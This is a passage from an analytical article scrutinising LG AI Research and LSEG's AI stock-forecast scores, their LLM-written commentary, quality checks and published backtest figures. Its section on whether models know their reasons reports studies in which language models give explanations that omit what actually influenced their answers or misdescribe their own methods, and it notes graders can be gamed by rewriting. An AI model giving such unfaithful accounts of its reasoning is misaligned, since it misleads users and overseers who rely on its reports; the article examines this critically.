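A draft that correctly described the fire and its likely effect on chip supplies would pass all four checks, even if the model had lowered the score because the share price had risen earlier. To catch that mistake, a checker would have to compare the text with how the model produced the forecast, and LG's list doesn't include that comparison.

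Regenerating rejected drafts still reduces the errors that the checks can detect. Suppose that 30 percent of drafts contain an invented fact, that the checks catch 80 percent of these and never reject a sound draft, and that each new draft has the same chance of error as the first. Of every 100 drafts, 70 sound ones and 6 with invented facts would pass. About 8 percent of delivered texts (6/76) would therefore contain an invented fact, which over 5,000 stocks is about 400 texts, compared with 1,500 without the checks. But if 30 percent of drafts gave the wrong reason for the score and the checks could not detect this, 30 percent of delivered texts would also give the wrong reason.

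LG has not published its pass mark or the share of drafts that fail. It also hasn't said whether people audit a sample, or what happens to a text that is still failing when delivery is due at 4:30 a.m. In the July 2026 agreement on Korean stocks, LG AI Research and KOSCOM promised to keep evaluating the validity of the evidence behind the scores and the quality and completeness of the commentary. Checking the evidence is useful because bad data can spoil a score however good the text is, but valid evidence and a complete text can still be poorly connected.

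### The two methods LG cites

LG cites two academic papers in its account of quality control but does not explain how it uses them. Both first appeared in 2024 and tested language models that are now several generations old.

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to make a language model grade text more as people would. The model answers a fixed set of questions about a text, one at a time, and gives a probability for each possible mark from 1 to 4. A small neural network then uses these probabilities to predict the overall mark that a particular human judge would give. In this study, the network learned from 741 ratings of artificial conversations about computer problems, given by a pool of 24 judges.

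The researchers then tested the method on 223 conversations between real people and an AI assistant. When they asked the language model only for an overall mark, its typical error was 0.90 points, worse than the 0.82 from giving every conversation the average mark. With the full set of questions and the extra network, the error fell to 0.42, but the correlation with the human marks was only 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. These two results are hard to reconcile, because the errors imply that the method explains about three quarters of the variation in the marks, while a correlation of 0.35 would normally mean about 12 percent.

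The more important limitation for LG is that the method predicts human satisfaction. The researchers also tried an existing tool that measures the percentage of factually correct sentences, and its results had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the judges' satisfaction. When they removed the question about the presence of citations from their own method, its correlation with satisfaction fell from 0.35 to 0.08. Such a grader could therefore help LG find commentary that readers would consider thin or unsupported, but it measures plausibility rather than accuracy. Hashemi and colleagues also warn that it becomes less reliable once people or systems start writing texts to score well on it, as happens when a commentary is rewritten until it passes.

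*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based grading, cites a 2026 method that fixes the questions in advance and ties each mark to evidence. That could make it harder for a fluent but unsupported text to pass, but the evidence would still be about the company, not the forecast.

The other method tries to reconstruct a question from its answer. A language model first answers a question such as "What actors played in the 1995 movie Jumanji?" One or more models are then given only the answer and try to reconstruct the question several times. A program converts the original question and the reconstructions into embeddings and measures how similar they are. If the answer is an invented cast list, the reconstructions will probably name other films, so the similarity will be low.

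Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *InterrogateLLM* with questions about films, books and capital cities. The smallest model they tested, a version of Meta's Llama 2, gave wrong answers to 87 percent of the film questions. A group of three models working backwards told right answers from wrong ones with a balanced accuracy of 81 percent, where guessing would score 50. The best result for answers about books from GPT-3, a stronger model, was 67 percent.

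Applied to commentary, the method might catch a text so generic that nobody could tell which company it was about. It would be much worse at finding one wrong figure. Yehuda and colleagues found that when a model listed a film's real cast plus one actor who wasn't in it, the reconstruction still led to the right film and the error went unnoticed. A commentary that correctly described Nvidia's business but gave its revenue growth as 21 percent instead of 12 would be a similar case. The researchers left for future work the case where a model answers from documents it is given, as LG's writer does. For that task, comparing each sentence directly with the source documents would be more useful.

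### Do language models know their own reasons?

Weights & Biases writes that the language model that processes market information also writes the explanations. Research published in 2025 gives good reason to doubt that the model can therefore report what it did.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful explanation would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations did so in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, which suggests that checking whether an explanation contains enough information would not have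 excluded them.

Planted hints are artificial, and a study without them found much lower rates. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one thing is bigger than another and then the reverse. Some models gave the same yes or no answer to both and justified each with a sensible-looking argument. Since the two answers contradict each other, at least one argument must have been an excuse for an answer the model was inclined to give anyway. The researchers found this in 13 percent of cases for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering.

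Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly in the first study, which counted only cases where the hint had changed the answer, and very well in the second, which counted inconsistencies among all the pairs of questions. Neither rate would apply to stock commentary, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. But the studies do show that a model can write a coherent argument that leaves out what influenced it.

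*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1. It had learned to give that explanation from human writing, separately from learning to add.

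LG's case differs because much of the forecast probably comes from EXAONE Forecast, a separate time-series model. The language model that writes the commentary has no access to that model's calculations. The separation could still make a faithful commentary easier to produce, because LG can run controlled experiments on the time-series model and give the language model the results. Without those results, the language model is like a journalist who explains yesterday's market fall by picking the most sensible story from the day's news.

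### A test customers could request

The direct way to check a stated reason is to remove the data behind it and rerun the forecast. Suppose a company has a score of 72 and the commentary attributes this to strong quarterly earnings. LG could delete the earnings release and related articles from that day's data, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the score changes. Customers can't run this test because they receive only the scores and text.

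One rerun wouldn't be enough, because the score might change by a point or two even with identical data if the system involves any randomness. Suppose repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. With ten runs of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/10), or about 0.9 points. A change of 1 point would then be indistinguishable from chance, but a change of 10 points would be clear.

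The test should also include a factor that the commentary doesn't mention. In this made-up example, the commentary doesn't mention that the stock has risen sharply over the past month, so LG also replaces that month's prices with ones that follow the market.

| Data used for the forecast | Average score over ten runs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 72 |
| Without the earnings news | 71 |
| Without the price rise | 58 |
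| Without either | 49 |

Removing the earnings news alone lowers the score by 1 point, so the commentary seems to be wrong. But the shares may have risen because of the earnings, in which case the price history still contains much of the same information. Once the price rise is gone, removing the earnings news costs another 9 points. A common way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages an input's effect over every order in which one could remove the inputs. Here there are only two orders:

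Earnings news: ½ × [(72 − 71) + (58 − 49)] = 5 points

Price rise: ½ × [(72 − 58) + (71 − 49)] = 18 points

The price rise and good earnings together account for the full 23-point difference between 72 and 49. The commentary mentioned the earnings, which did affect the score, but left out the price rise, which had more than three times the effect. A faithful commentary would have started with the price rise and perhaps added that good earnings had contributed.

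Twenty groups of inputs have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. LG wouldn't need to do this for every stock every night. It could test a few hundred randomly chosen commentaries and publish how often the first reason given was among the largest influences on the score. The result could still be misleading if the model handled missing data oddly, so replacing strong earnings with an ordinary earnings report would be better than deleting them.

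For Workspace, another of its products, LSEG publishes an "AI Explainability Note" that explains how the product uses AI, what controls exist and what the limitations are. A similar note on the scores could state whether the writer receives measurements of influence and how the commentary did in a test like this one.

### Daily scores, possibly weekly text

A commentary can explain a score only if both come from the same forecast, so it matters how often new text arrives. The Korea Times reported during the trials in November 2025 that it arrived weekly, while LG's own descriptions imply that it arrives daily. LSEG's fact sheet uses "daily" only for the score. LG may have moved from weekly to daily text after the trials, or the two companies may have described the same schedule differently.

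If the commentary were weekly, 5,000 stocks would get 25,000 scores in a five-day week but only 5,000 commentaries, so four in five scores would have no commentary of their own. Most of the time this would do little harm, because a four-week forecast shouldn't change much from one day to the next. It would matter more when an important event moved the score, which is also when customers would most want an explanation. If the commentary came out on Monday and the TSMC fire happened on Tuesday, Wednesday's lower score for Nvidia would come with a commentary that didn't mention the fire. A fund that filed the two together would have an inaccurate record of its reasons, even if Monday's commentary was faithful to Monday's score.

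A customer can find out whether the text changes daily by comparing the files from a single week. If a stock's score stays at 70 from Monday to Friday but the main reason in the commentary changes each day, the customer has reason to be suspicious, since some of those reasons may have more to do with the day's headlines than with the forecast.

### What the commentary is good for

LG argues that a score of 92 might not inspire confidence on its own, and that clear reasoning lets users trust it "with far greater conviction". This benefit is doubtful. In LG's historical test, more than 40 percent of the highest-scoring stocks failed to rise, and a capable language model could have written a persuasive case for each of them. If the commentary is equally convincing for good and bad forecasts, it makes customers more confident but does not make them more accurate.

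The better argument for the commentary is that it gives people something to check. LG leaves the final decision to them, according to the headline of Edaily's interview with Lee Hwa-young, *AI 애널리스트 4명이 매일 8000개 기업 분석…투자 판단은 사람이* (2026). Suppose the text for a small company with a score of 88 cites a new supply contract. The customer looks up the company's filing and finds that the contract belongs to another company with a similar name. The system may have made the mistake only when it wrote the text, so the contract may not have affected the score. But the customer has thousands of other stocks to choose from and loses little by skipping this one.

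Checking is also practical on a small scale. A fund that buys the 20 highest-scoring stocks each month could spend 15 minutes on each commentary and finish in five hours. For a nano-cap that no analyst follows, the commentary may be the only recent summary available, and it can point the reader to a filing they would otherwise have missed. The commentary can help in these ways even if it doesn't faithfully explain the score, but it must be specific enough to check, with dates, figures and named sources. LG's tests for sufficient information and supporting evidence should help with that.

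A false statement in the commentary is a good reason to be wary of a score, but an accurate commentary is only weak evidence that the score is sound. The score in the share-split example was worthless even though demand for the industry's products really was weak.

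## What do the published accuracy figures show?

The direct evidence about the scores is how well they have forecast prices. LG AI Research has published results for 2020 to 2024, all from historical tests, and LSEG has published one result for 2025.

| What the companies tested | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks with scores of 81 to 100 | January 2021 to December 2024 | Average return of +3.1% over 20 trading days; 57% rose |
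| Stocks with scores of 1 to 20 | January 2021 to December 2024 | Average return of −4.0% over 20 trading days; 59% fell |
| A portfolio based on the scores | 2020 to 2024 | More than 35 percentage points ahead of the S&P 500 in total |
| The 20 highest-scoring stocks, in equal amounts, reselected monthly | 2025 | 36.92%, against 16.36% for SPY |

LSEG labels its portfolio "illustrative only". The result leaves out fees, trading costs and slippage (the difference between the price a trader expects and the price they get). LG does not mention costs in its account of the 2020 to 2024 portfolio.

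### Are 57 and 59 percent better than chance?

LG compares its hit rates with a coin toss, but stocks rise less than half the time. Bessembinder (2018) found in *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* that fewer than half of the monthly returns on US common stocks from 1926 to 2016 were positive, and only 47.8 percent beat one-month US Treasury bills. The market as a whole still rose, because a stock can gain several hundred percent but cannot lose more than 100. The average stock gained 1.13 percent a month, according to *The Skewedness of Stock Returns*, a post about the study on the blog Crossing Wall Street. A 57 percent hit rate for rises is therefore slightly better than the comparison with a coin toss suggests, and a 59 percent hit rate for falls is slightly worse.

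The base rate also depends on company size and the year. According to CXO Advisory's summary of Bessembinder's study, most stocks beat Treasury bills over ten-year periods only among the largest 40 percent of companies. The rate varies even more from year to year. S&P Global's *U.S. Equities Market Attributes December 2025* reports that 139 stocks in the S&P 500 rose in 2022 and 332 in 2024. Predicting a rise for every stock in the index would therefore have been right far more often in 2024 than in 2022.

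LG does not give the size of the companies in each group, but its figures give some indication. If returns follow a bell curve, a 57 percent chance of a rise puts the average return 0.176 standard deviations above zero. An average of 3.1 percent then implies a standard deviation of about 17.6 percentage points over 20 days (3.1/0.176). The same calculation for the low scores also gives 17.6. Bessembinder found a monthly standard deviation of 18.1 for individual stocks of all sizes. Both groups therefore look like a cross-section of the whole market, including small companies, though this is only a rough guide because real returns are more lopsided than a bell curve. This makes a base rate of just under half reasonable for both.

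Among the high-scoring stocks, 57 percent rose, compared with at most 41 percent of the low-scoring ones. No single base rate could explain both results. The gap of at least 16 points is the best evidence in LG's favour, provided that the high and low scores come from the same dates.

The published accuracy figures may not show that the model can tell one stock from another. LG pooled four years of scores, so a model can do well just by giving more high scores before good months than before bad ones. Suppose 60 percent of stocks rise in a good month, with an average gain of 5 percent, and 40 percent rise in a bad month, with an average loss of 5 percent. A model that picked stocks at random would still do well if it gave high scores to 1,000 stocks in the good month and 200 in the bad one, and low scores to 200 in the good month and 1,000 in the bad one.

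| Group | Good month | Bad month | Pooled hit rate | Pooled average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 600 of 1,000 rise | 80 of 200 rise | 57% | +3.3% |
| Low scores | 80 of 200 fall | 600 of 1,000 fall | 57% | −3.3% |

These made-up results are close to the published ones. Predicting the direction of the whole market would be valuable, perhaps more so than picking stocks. But four years contain only a few big turns in the market, so a few lucky predictions could produce the whole effect. Look-ahead bias could also produce it. LG could settle the question by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring stocks separately on each date.

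### Five million scores, about 50 periods

Four years have about 1,000 trading days, so a system that scores 5,000 stocks a day would produce about five million scores. If the top group held 500 stocks on a typical day, the 57 percent hit rate would be based on 500,000 forecasts. If those forecasts were independent, the hit rate would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error in an estimate) of only 0.07 percentage points. It would then be about 100 standard errors above 50 percent, too far for luck to explain.

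But the forecasts overlap, and four years contain only about 50 separate 20-day periods. Daily forecasts provide more information than one forecast every 20 days, because stocks enter and leave the top group, but far less than 20 times as much. Stocks also move together, so in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States, nearly every high score would have been wrong, however many there were.

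If *T* is the number of separate periods, *n* the number of stocks in the group and *c* the correlation between two stocks' hits in the same period, the standard error of a hit rate near 50 percent is approximately:

√[ (0.25/*T*) × (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*) ]

Bessembinder's figures allow a rough estimate of *c*. The monthly standard deviation was 7.3 percent for an equal-weighted portfolio of all US stocks and 18.1 percent for individual stocks. Diversification removes company-specific movements, so 7.3²/18.1² gives the average correlation between returns, about 0.16. The direction of a return contains less information than its size, so the correlation between hits is lower, at about 0.10 if returns follow a bell curve. The table uses 50 periods and 500 stocks.

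| Correlation between returns | Correlation between hits | Standard error of the hit rate | Equivalent number of independent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 points | 25,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.3 points | 1,500 |
| 0.16 | 0.10 | 2.3 points | 470 |
| 0.30 | 0.19 | 3.1 points | 260 |

If the correlation is 0.16, half a million forecasts carry about as much information as 470 independent ones. A hit rate of 57 percent is then three standard errors above 50 percent, which would happen by chance about once in 850 attempts. If the correlation is 0.30, it would happen by chance about once in 80 attempts.

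Either way, chance is an unlikely explanation if LG fixed its method before it saw the results. Developers normally try many versions of a model, though, and keep the best one. If a team tested 50 unrelated versions with no skill on the same four years, there would be about an even chance that at least one would achieve a one-in-80 result. LG has not said how many versions it tried or whether it kept any of the four years out of development.

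The average returns suggest that the system was better at finding losers than winners. The high-scoring group's 3.1 percent is two percentage points above the long-run monthly average of 1.1 percent, and the low-scoring group's −4.0 percent is five points below it. If each group's returns fluctuated about as much as those of Bessembinder's equal-weighted portfolio, its average over 50 periods would have a standard error of about 7.3/√50, or one percentage point. Most customers would find it harder to make money from the low scores. A fund can avoid a stock it expects to fall, but to profit it has to borrow the shares and sell them, and shares in small companies are often expensive or impossible to borrow.

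### Do the scores contain anything new?

In investing, a factor is a known characteristic that tends to go with higher or lower returns. The best-known example is momentum, the tendency of stocks that have risen over the past year to keep rising for a while. If the forecast score mostly measured momentum, customers could calculate it themselves from free price data.

LG compared its scores with factors such as momentum and volatility using Spearman correlations, which compare the order of stocks on two lists. It reports that the scores are "largely independent" of these factors and says this proves that they offer a new way to look at the market. The low correlations are useful to customers who already use these factors only if the scores also predict returns, because random numbers would be independent of the factors too.

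Small correlations can also add up. If a score had a correlation of 0.3 with each of five unrelated factors, each factor would account for 0.3², or 9 percent, of the variation in the score, and together they would account for 45 percent. A stricter test would use all the factors at once to predict the score, then check whether the part they don't explain still forecasts returns.

A correlation across 5,000 stocks may also hide a pattern among the highest and lowest scores. Suppose the system gives very high and very low scores mainly to volatile stocks, because it expects them to move most, and middling scores to steady ones. The correlation between score and volatility would be close to zero, since the high and low scores cancel out. A portfolio of the 20 highest-scoring stocks would still be mostly volatile companies, and would probably rise more than the index in a strong year for the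 market such as 2025.

### Thirty-five points in five years

The 35 points of excess return accumulated over five years in which the index did very well, and they amount to a little under 4 points a year. The S&P 500 returned 97.02 percent from 2020 to 2024, including dividends, according to Carey and Leonteos in *Stocks in the New Millennium*. A $10,000 investment in the index would have grown to about $19,700, and one that returned 35 points more would have grown to about $23,200. Those are annual returns of 14.5 percent and 18.3 percent.

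Many fund managers would welcome a lead of 4 points a year if it lasted. LG says the portfolio "consistently outperformed" the index, but the total alone cannot show this, because a portfolio that got 18 percent ahead of the index in 2020 and matched it for the next four years would end with the same total. The portfolio test includes 2020 but the hit-rate test does not, and LG does not explain the difference. The market crashed and recovered within months that year, so one or two good decisions could have had an unusually large effect on the total.

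The portfolio also did much worse than the high-scoring group's returns would suggest. Earning 3.1 percent in each of 50 periods would have multiplied an investor's money by 4.6 in four years, but LG's portfolio multiplied it by about 2.3 in five. The portfolio may have left out small companies whose shares are hard to buy, or spread its money well beyond the top group. Alternatively, high scores may have been most common just before strong months. The pooled average would then give those months extra weight, while a portfolio that is always fully invested earns each month's return only once. This last explanation would fit the market-timing example above.

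LG adds that the portfolio improved on the S&P 500 in three measures of risk: the Sharpe ratio, drawdown and the information ratio. The Sharpe ratio divides the return above that of safe short-term investments by its standard deviation. Drawdown is the fall from a portfolio's highest value to a later low. The information ratio divides the average excess return over an index by the standard deviation of that excess. The S&P 500's information ratio against itself would be zero divided by zero, so LG must have used a different comparison for that measure.

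### How lucky would 2025 have to be?

LSEG's gap of 20.56 points in 2025 is more than five times the yearly average from the earlier portfolio, but its size does not show that the system improved. The results of a portfolio with only 20 stocks vary widely from year to year, even if the stocks are chosen at random.

Bessembinder's figures again give a rough idea of how widely. Taking the shared movement out of a typical stock's monthly standard deviation leaves √(18.1² − 7.3²), or about 16.6 points. Averaging 20 stocks reduces this to 16.6/√20, or 3.7 points a month, which is 12.8 points over a year. The 20 random stocks would have beaten the average of all stocks by 20.56 points or more about one year in 18. The answer depends heavily on what kind of stocks they are:

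| Standard deviation of each stock's own movements over a year | The same for 20 stocks together | Chance of a lead of at least 20.56 points by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 35 points (steadier, mostly large companies) | 7.8 points | 1 in 230 |
| 57 points (average in Bessembinder's data) | 12.8 points | 1 in 18 |
| 80 points (volatile small companies) | 17.9 points | 1 in 8 |

Luck alone has a one-in-18 chance of producing such a result. The chance that the product has skill is not therefore 17 in 18, because it also depends on how common skill is among similar products. If one in ten of them has a true advantage of 10 points a year and the rest have none, then with the middle row's figures, a lead of 20.56 points is about 2.6 times as likely for a product with the advantage as for one without it. The result would raise the probability that this product has the advantage from 10 percent to about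 22 percent. That is useful evidence, but it leaves a sceptical customer with good reason to remain sceptical.

The choice to hold 20 stocks and change them monthly could also matter. LSEG does not say whether it chose this rule before 2025 began. If it had calculated results for five unrelated portfolios and published the best, the chance of at least one such lead by luck would rise from about 5 percent to 24 percent. Portfolios of the top 10, 20 and 50 stocks would overlap, so choosing among them would raise the chance by less.

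By the same method, the five-year result proves little. LG does not say how many stocks its earlier portfolio held. If it also held 20 typical stocks, its average lead would have a standard error of 12.8/√5, or 5.7 points a year, and random selection would produce a lead of at least 3.8 points about one time in four. With 100 stocks, it would do so about one time in 14. A 20-stock portfolio would need to maintain a lead of 3.8 points a year for about 45 years to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance.

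### Is SPY the right comparison?

SPY's 16.36 percent gain for 2025 appears to leave out dividends. It is almost the same as the 16.39 percent S&P Global reports for the S&P 500 without dividends, compared with 17.88 percent with them. If LSEG included dividends in the portfolio's 36.92 percent, a fair comparison would reduce the lead to about 19 points. If LSEG left them out of both figures, the comparison is fairer, though the portfolio and the index probably paid different amounts. Dividends explain only a small part of the lead in either case.

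Company size is a bigger problem, because SPY holds only about a tenth as many companies as the scores cover, all of them large. If high scores were equally common among large and small companies, only about two of the top 20 would be in SPY. LSEG does not say whether it limited the portfolio to large companies or required a minimum amount of daily trading.

Comparing LG's portfolio with the S&P 500 probably understated its performance from 2020 to 2024. According to Carey and Leonteos, the S&P 500 returned 97 percent over that period, while S&P's index of medium-sized companies returned 64 percent and its index of small companies returned 49 percent. If LG's portfolio held mostly small companies and still beat the S&P 500 by 35 points, it beat the index of similar-sized companies by more than 80 points.

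It is harder to tell whether SPY was an easy or a demanding benchmark in 2025. Seven technology giants produced much of the index's gain, and S&P Global calculates that without them the index would have returned 10.4 percent instead of 17.9 percent. Few portfolios of 20 stocks drawn from the whole market would have held any of the seven, which made SPY harder to beat. But Franklin Templeton's *How a year of uncertainty became a year of double-digit returns* describes a strong recovery in small and very small companies after the market's low point that spring. FTSE Russell's *Equity Factor Insights Q4 2025*, from LSEG's own index business, however, reports that smaller companies lagged in the third and fourth quarters, on average across several regions. The two accounts cover different markets and define small companies differently, so both may be right.

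Risk matters as well as size. Suppose that the 20 stocks tended to move 1.5 times as much as the market, and that cash earned 4 percent in 2025. With no skill in stock selection, the portfolio's expected return would have been 4 + 1.5 × (17.88 − 4), or about 25 percent, 7 points more than the index. In a falling market, its expected loss would have been larger than the index's.

The fairest simple benchmark would be equal amounts of every stock eligible for the portfolio, rebalanced on the same days. It would show what someone could have earned from the same companies without the scores. A separate calculation could then adjust for risk.

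The portfolio measures excess return, but the score forecasts only whether a stock will rise. *How AI Is Transforming Index Construction* (Watts, 2026) describes the competing 3AI score as a forecast of excess return over the next 12 months, so an excess return tests it directly. LSEG's portfolio tests only whether the order of the very highest scores is useful. It doesn't show whether a score of 60 is useful, although most of the stocks that a customer already owns will have scores far from the top 20.

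### Which of the 2025 scores were live?

The launch ceremony was on 19 September. If LSEG reselected the stocks at the start of each month, customers could have received the scores used for at most three of the year's 12 monthly portfolios, those for October, November and December. The Korea Times' *LG, LSEG launch AI-powered equity forecast service* (2025), a report on the November trials, independently confirms this for December but not for October or November.

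The scores behind the other nine portfolios could still be genuine forecasts. LG may have run the system privately from January and stored each day's scores before it knew what would happen, so hindsight could not have improved them. Or it may have finished the system in the summer and applied it to the earlier months, which would make most of the year a historical test. In its fact sheet, LSEG calls them "AI-Generated Equity Forecast Scores" for 2025 without specifying which LG did.

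The 2025 result may be more trustworthy than the earlier ones, because LG's published tests end in December 2024 and the developers may not have used 2025 data to choose the model. If they didn't, 2025 is the first year of results that they could not have used, even unintentionally, to make the system look good.

A monthly breakdown would show how much of the portfolio's lead over SPY came after the launch. If the portfolio was already 20 points ahead at the end of September and then only kept pace with SPY, nearly all of the lead came before the launch. A lead gained mostly in the last three months would be more impressive, although three months of results from a 20-stock portfolio are still very little evidence.

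### Palantir and Kezar

LG's two sample scores, 92 for Palantir and 12 for Kezar Life Sciences, both proved right, but LG does not say how far the prices moved.

Random scores could produce equally good examples. If 5,000 stocks had scores spread evenly from 1 to 100, about 450 would score 92 or more and about 600 would score 12 or less. If half of each group moved in the predicted direction by chance, LG could pair any of 225 successful high scores with any of 300 successful low ones, which gives 67,500 possible pairs from a single day.

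By LG's own figures, a high-scoring stock rises 57 percent of the time and a low-scoring stock falls 59 percent of the time. If the two forecasts are independent, both would be right about 34 percent of the time (0.57 × 0.59), compared with 25 percent for two coin tosses. Even if the system works as well as LG says, about two in three such pairs named in advance should contain at least one wrong forecast.

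### The figures that would settle it

Neither company appears to have published results for 2026, and there is no sign of an outside evaluation of the scores. In June 2026, LSEG's description of the product on treasuryXL, a website for corporate finance staff, included no accuracy figures, though the scores had been live for at least seven months. LG AI Research's announcement of the Korean service in July didn't include any either.

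LSEG could most usefully publish every score since the launch, with the time at which customers received it. Returns should start from the first price at which a customer could have bought. LSEG could withhold each score until its four weeks are over, when it has little commercial value. To prove that nobody had changed the old scores, LSEG could publish a digital fingerprint of each day's file on the day of delivery, which anyone could later check against the full file. Customers who have stored the files since the launch could also do the evaluation themselves.

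The file must include companies that have since left the stock market. Bessembinder found that half of US stocks stayed in the database for less than seven and a half years, and that the most common lifetime result, rounded to the nearest 5 percent, was a loss of 100 percent. If one in 200 high-scoring stocks lost 80 percent and vanished from the data during each 20-day period, leaving them out would turn a true average return of 2.7 percent into an apparent 3.1 percent. Missing companies can also make returns look too low, since many leave the market after a buyer pays a high price for them. LG does not say how its tests treated such companies.

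LSEG's competitor S&P Global shows that regular reporting is possible. The *Alpha Signals Monthly Model Performance Report* (2025) covers S&P Global's stock-selection models month by month, with separate sections for large and small US companies. That separation would be especially important in any results LSEG publishes for 2026. By late May, the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies, had gained 17.7 percent for the year and the S&P 500 had gained 9.9 percent, according to International Business Times UK's *Small Caps Are Beating the S&P 500*. A portfolio that tracked the Russell 2000 would have beaten the S&P 500 fund SPY by nearly 8 percentage points without using any forecasts.

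Even a complete file would not yet give a precise hit rate. From the September 2025 ceremony to early December 2026 there were about 300 trading days, or 15 separate 20-day periods. With 500 high-scoring stocks and the same correlation of 0.16 between returns, the standard error would be 4.2 percentage points, so a true hit rate of 57 percent would be hard to tell from 50 percent. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring stocks on each date could give a clearer answer much sooner, because market-wide moves affect both groups and mostly cancel out.

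## What does independent research say about AI forecasts of stock returns?

No outsider appears to have tested the forecast scores, so the closest independent evidence comes from studies of similar methods. Researchers have tested both kinds of AI that LG combines, time-series models and language models, on US stocks. The models can usually forecast to some extent, but far less well than they forecast electricity use or road traffic. Some of the language models' results are also partly due to hindsight.

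### Large time-series models

*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025, updated November 2026) reports one of the largest tests, covering next-day return forecasts for about 10,000 US stocks from 2001 to 2023. It mainly tests Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, which were already trained on large, mostly non-financial datasets. Among the simpler methods, CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees, performed best.

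For each method, a simulated portfolio put half its money each day into the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and bet the other half against the tenth with the lowest. The table shows the results before trading costs when each model received the previous 512 days of returns.

| Model | Forecasts with the right direction | Annual return, equal amounts in each stock | Annual return, more money in larger companies |
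|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 51.2% | 47.0% | 3.5% |
| Chronos (large), as released | 51.0% | 20.2% | 3.3% |
| Chronos (large), with further training on stock returns | 50.3% | −0.9% | −1.2% |
| Chronos (small), trained only on stock returns | 51.4% | 36.8% | 11.1% |

A hit rate of 51.2 percent can produce a return of 47 percent because the portfolio placed about 300 small bets on each side every day and the errors mostly cancelled out. The return is unrealistic because replacing so many stocks daily is expensive, but it is still a useful measure of how well each model ranks stocks.

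By that measure, general training prepared Chronos poorly for forecasting stock returns. Trading on the released version's forecasts earned less than half as much as trading on CatBoost's, and further training on financial data made the results worse. A version with about a fifteenth as many parameters, trained from scratch on stock returns, did much better. Given only five days of past returns, the released version ranked stocks in roughly reverse order, and trading on its forecasts lost 31 percent a year. Rahimikia and colleagues attribute this to the model projecting recent movements forward, whereas daily returns tend to reverse.

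EXAONE Forecast, the general model that LG reportedly uses in the stock service, seems closest to Chronos as released, because LG trained it on simulated data for many purposes. One of the researchers' results is encouraging for LG's approach. Adding simulated series to real stock returns in training improved some models about as much as adding real company data did. But those models still learned from real stock returns, and LG has not said whether it trains EXAONE Forecast further on stock prices before using it for the scores.

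Much of the profit came from smaller companies, as the last column of the table shows. CatBoost's return fell from 47 percent to 3.5 percent when the portfolio put more money into larger ones. Across all the input lengths, CatBoost got the direction right 52.3 percent of the time for the smallest quarter of companies and 50.8 percent for the largest quarter. This supports LG's decision to cover small companies. But the study left out the smallest 5 percent of companies and US shares priced below $5, so it provides little evidence about many of LG's nano-caps.

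All these forecasts were for one day. In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026) forecast returns up to 20 business days ahead, as LG does, but for only five stocks: Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, JPMorgan and Meta. They used two definitions of return, which made ten tasks, and pretrained models had the lowest error in eight. But the improvement over predicting a return of zero was only about a tenth of a percent, and it was statistically clear for only one model on Amazon and another on Alphabet. All five companies are among the most closely watched in the world, so their returns are also among the hardest to forecast.

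Larger models do not reliably make better forecasts. *TailDART* (Chiang and Cambria, 2026) compared seven models on 73 financial series, including 20-day returns of stocks, currencies and market indices. Sundial, with 128 million parameters, had a typical 20-day error of 9.3 percentage points. A version of Chronos with 8 million parameters did equally well, and the researchers' own model, with 2.7 million, had an error half a percentage point higher.

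Some researchers report much larger gains. *FinCast* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a billion parameters, trained on more than 20 billion points of financial data. Its forecasting errors were on average 20 percent lower than those of rival methods that also had no training on the test data. That average covers stocks, currencies, cryptocurrencies and futures, and a lower average error does not show that a model can pick the better of two stocks. *StockGPT* (Mai, 2024) tested stock selection with a model trained only on daily US stock returns. Portfolios based on its forecasts performed strongly from 2001 to 2023, even when they changed their holdings only once a month. This agrees with the best Chronos result in the table, which also came from a model trained only on stock returns.

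### Forecast collapse

A forecasting model can have a low average error and still be useless for choosing stocks. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this when they forecast hourly returns for 1,000 US stocks in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*. The models predicted almost the same return for every stock, close to zero, and the small differences between forecasts were little help in predicting which stocks would do better. The researchers call this combination forecast collapse.

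The flatness is partly correct. One common training method penalises the square of the error, so a model that predicts a gain of 5 percent is penalised heavily if the stock falls. A model with little information does best by forecasting close to the average. Wan and colleagues show that if a set of forecasts has a correlation of *c* with the outcomes, the squared error is lowest when the forecasts vary *c* times as much as the outcomes do. With a correlation of 0.05, which would be respectable for stocks, the forecasts should vary only a twentieth as much as actual returns. If four-week returns have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, the standard deviation of the forecasts should be about half a point.

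Forecasts much closer to zero than the actual returns can still rank stocks correctly. If three stocks will return 10, 0 and −10 percent, forecasts of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 percent put them in the right order. But when 5,000 forecasts lie within one or two percentage points of each other, a tiny error can move a stock past hundreds of others, and the 20 stocks with the highest forecasts may be little better than a random selection.

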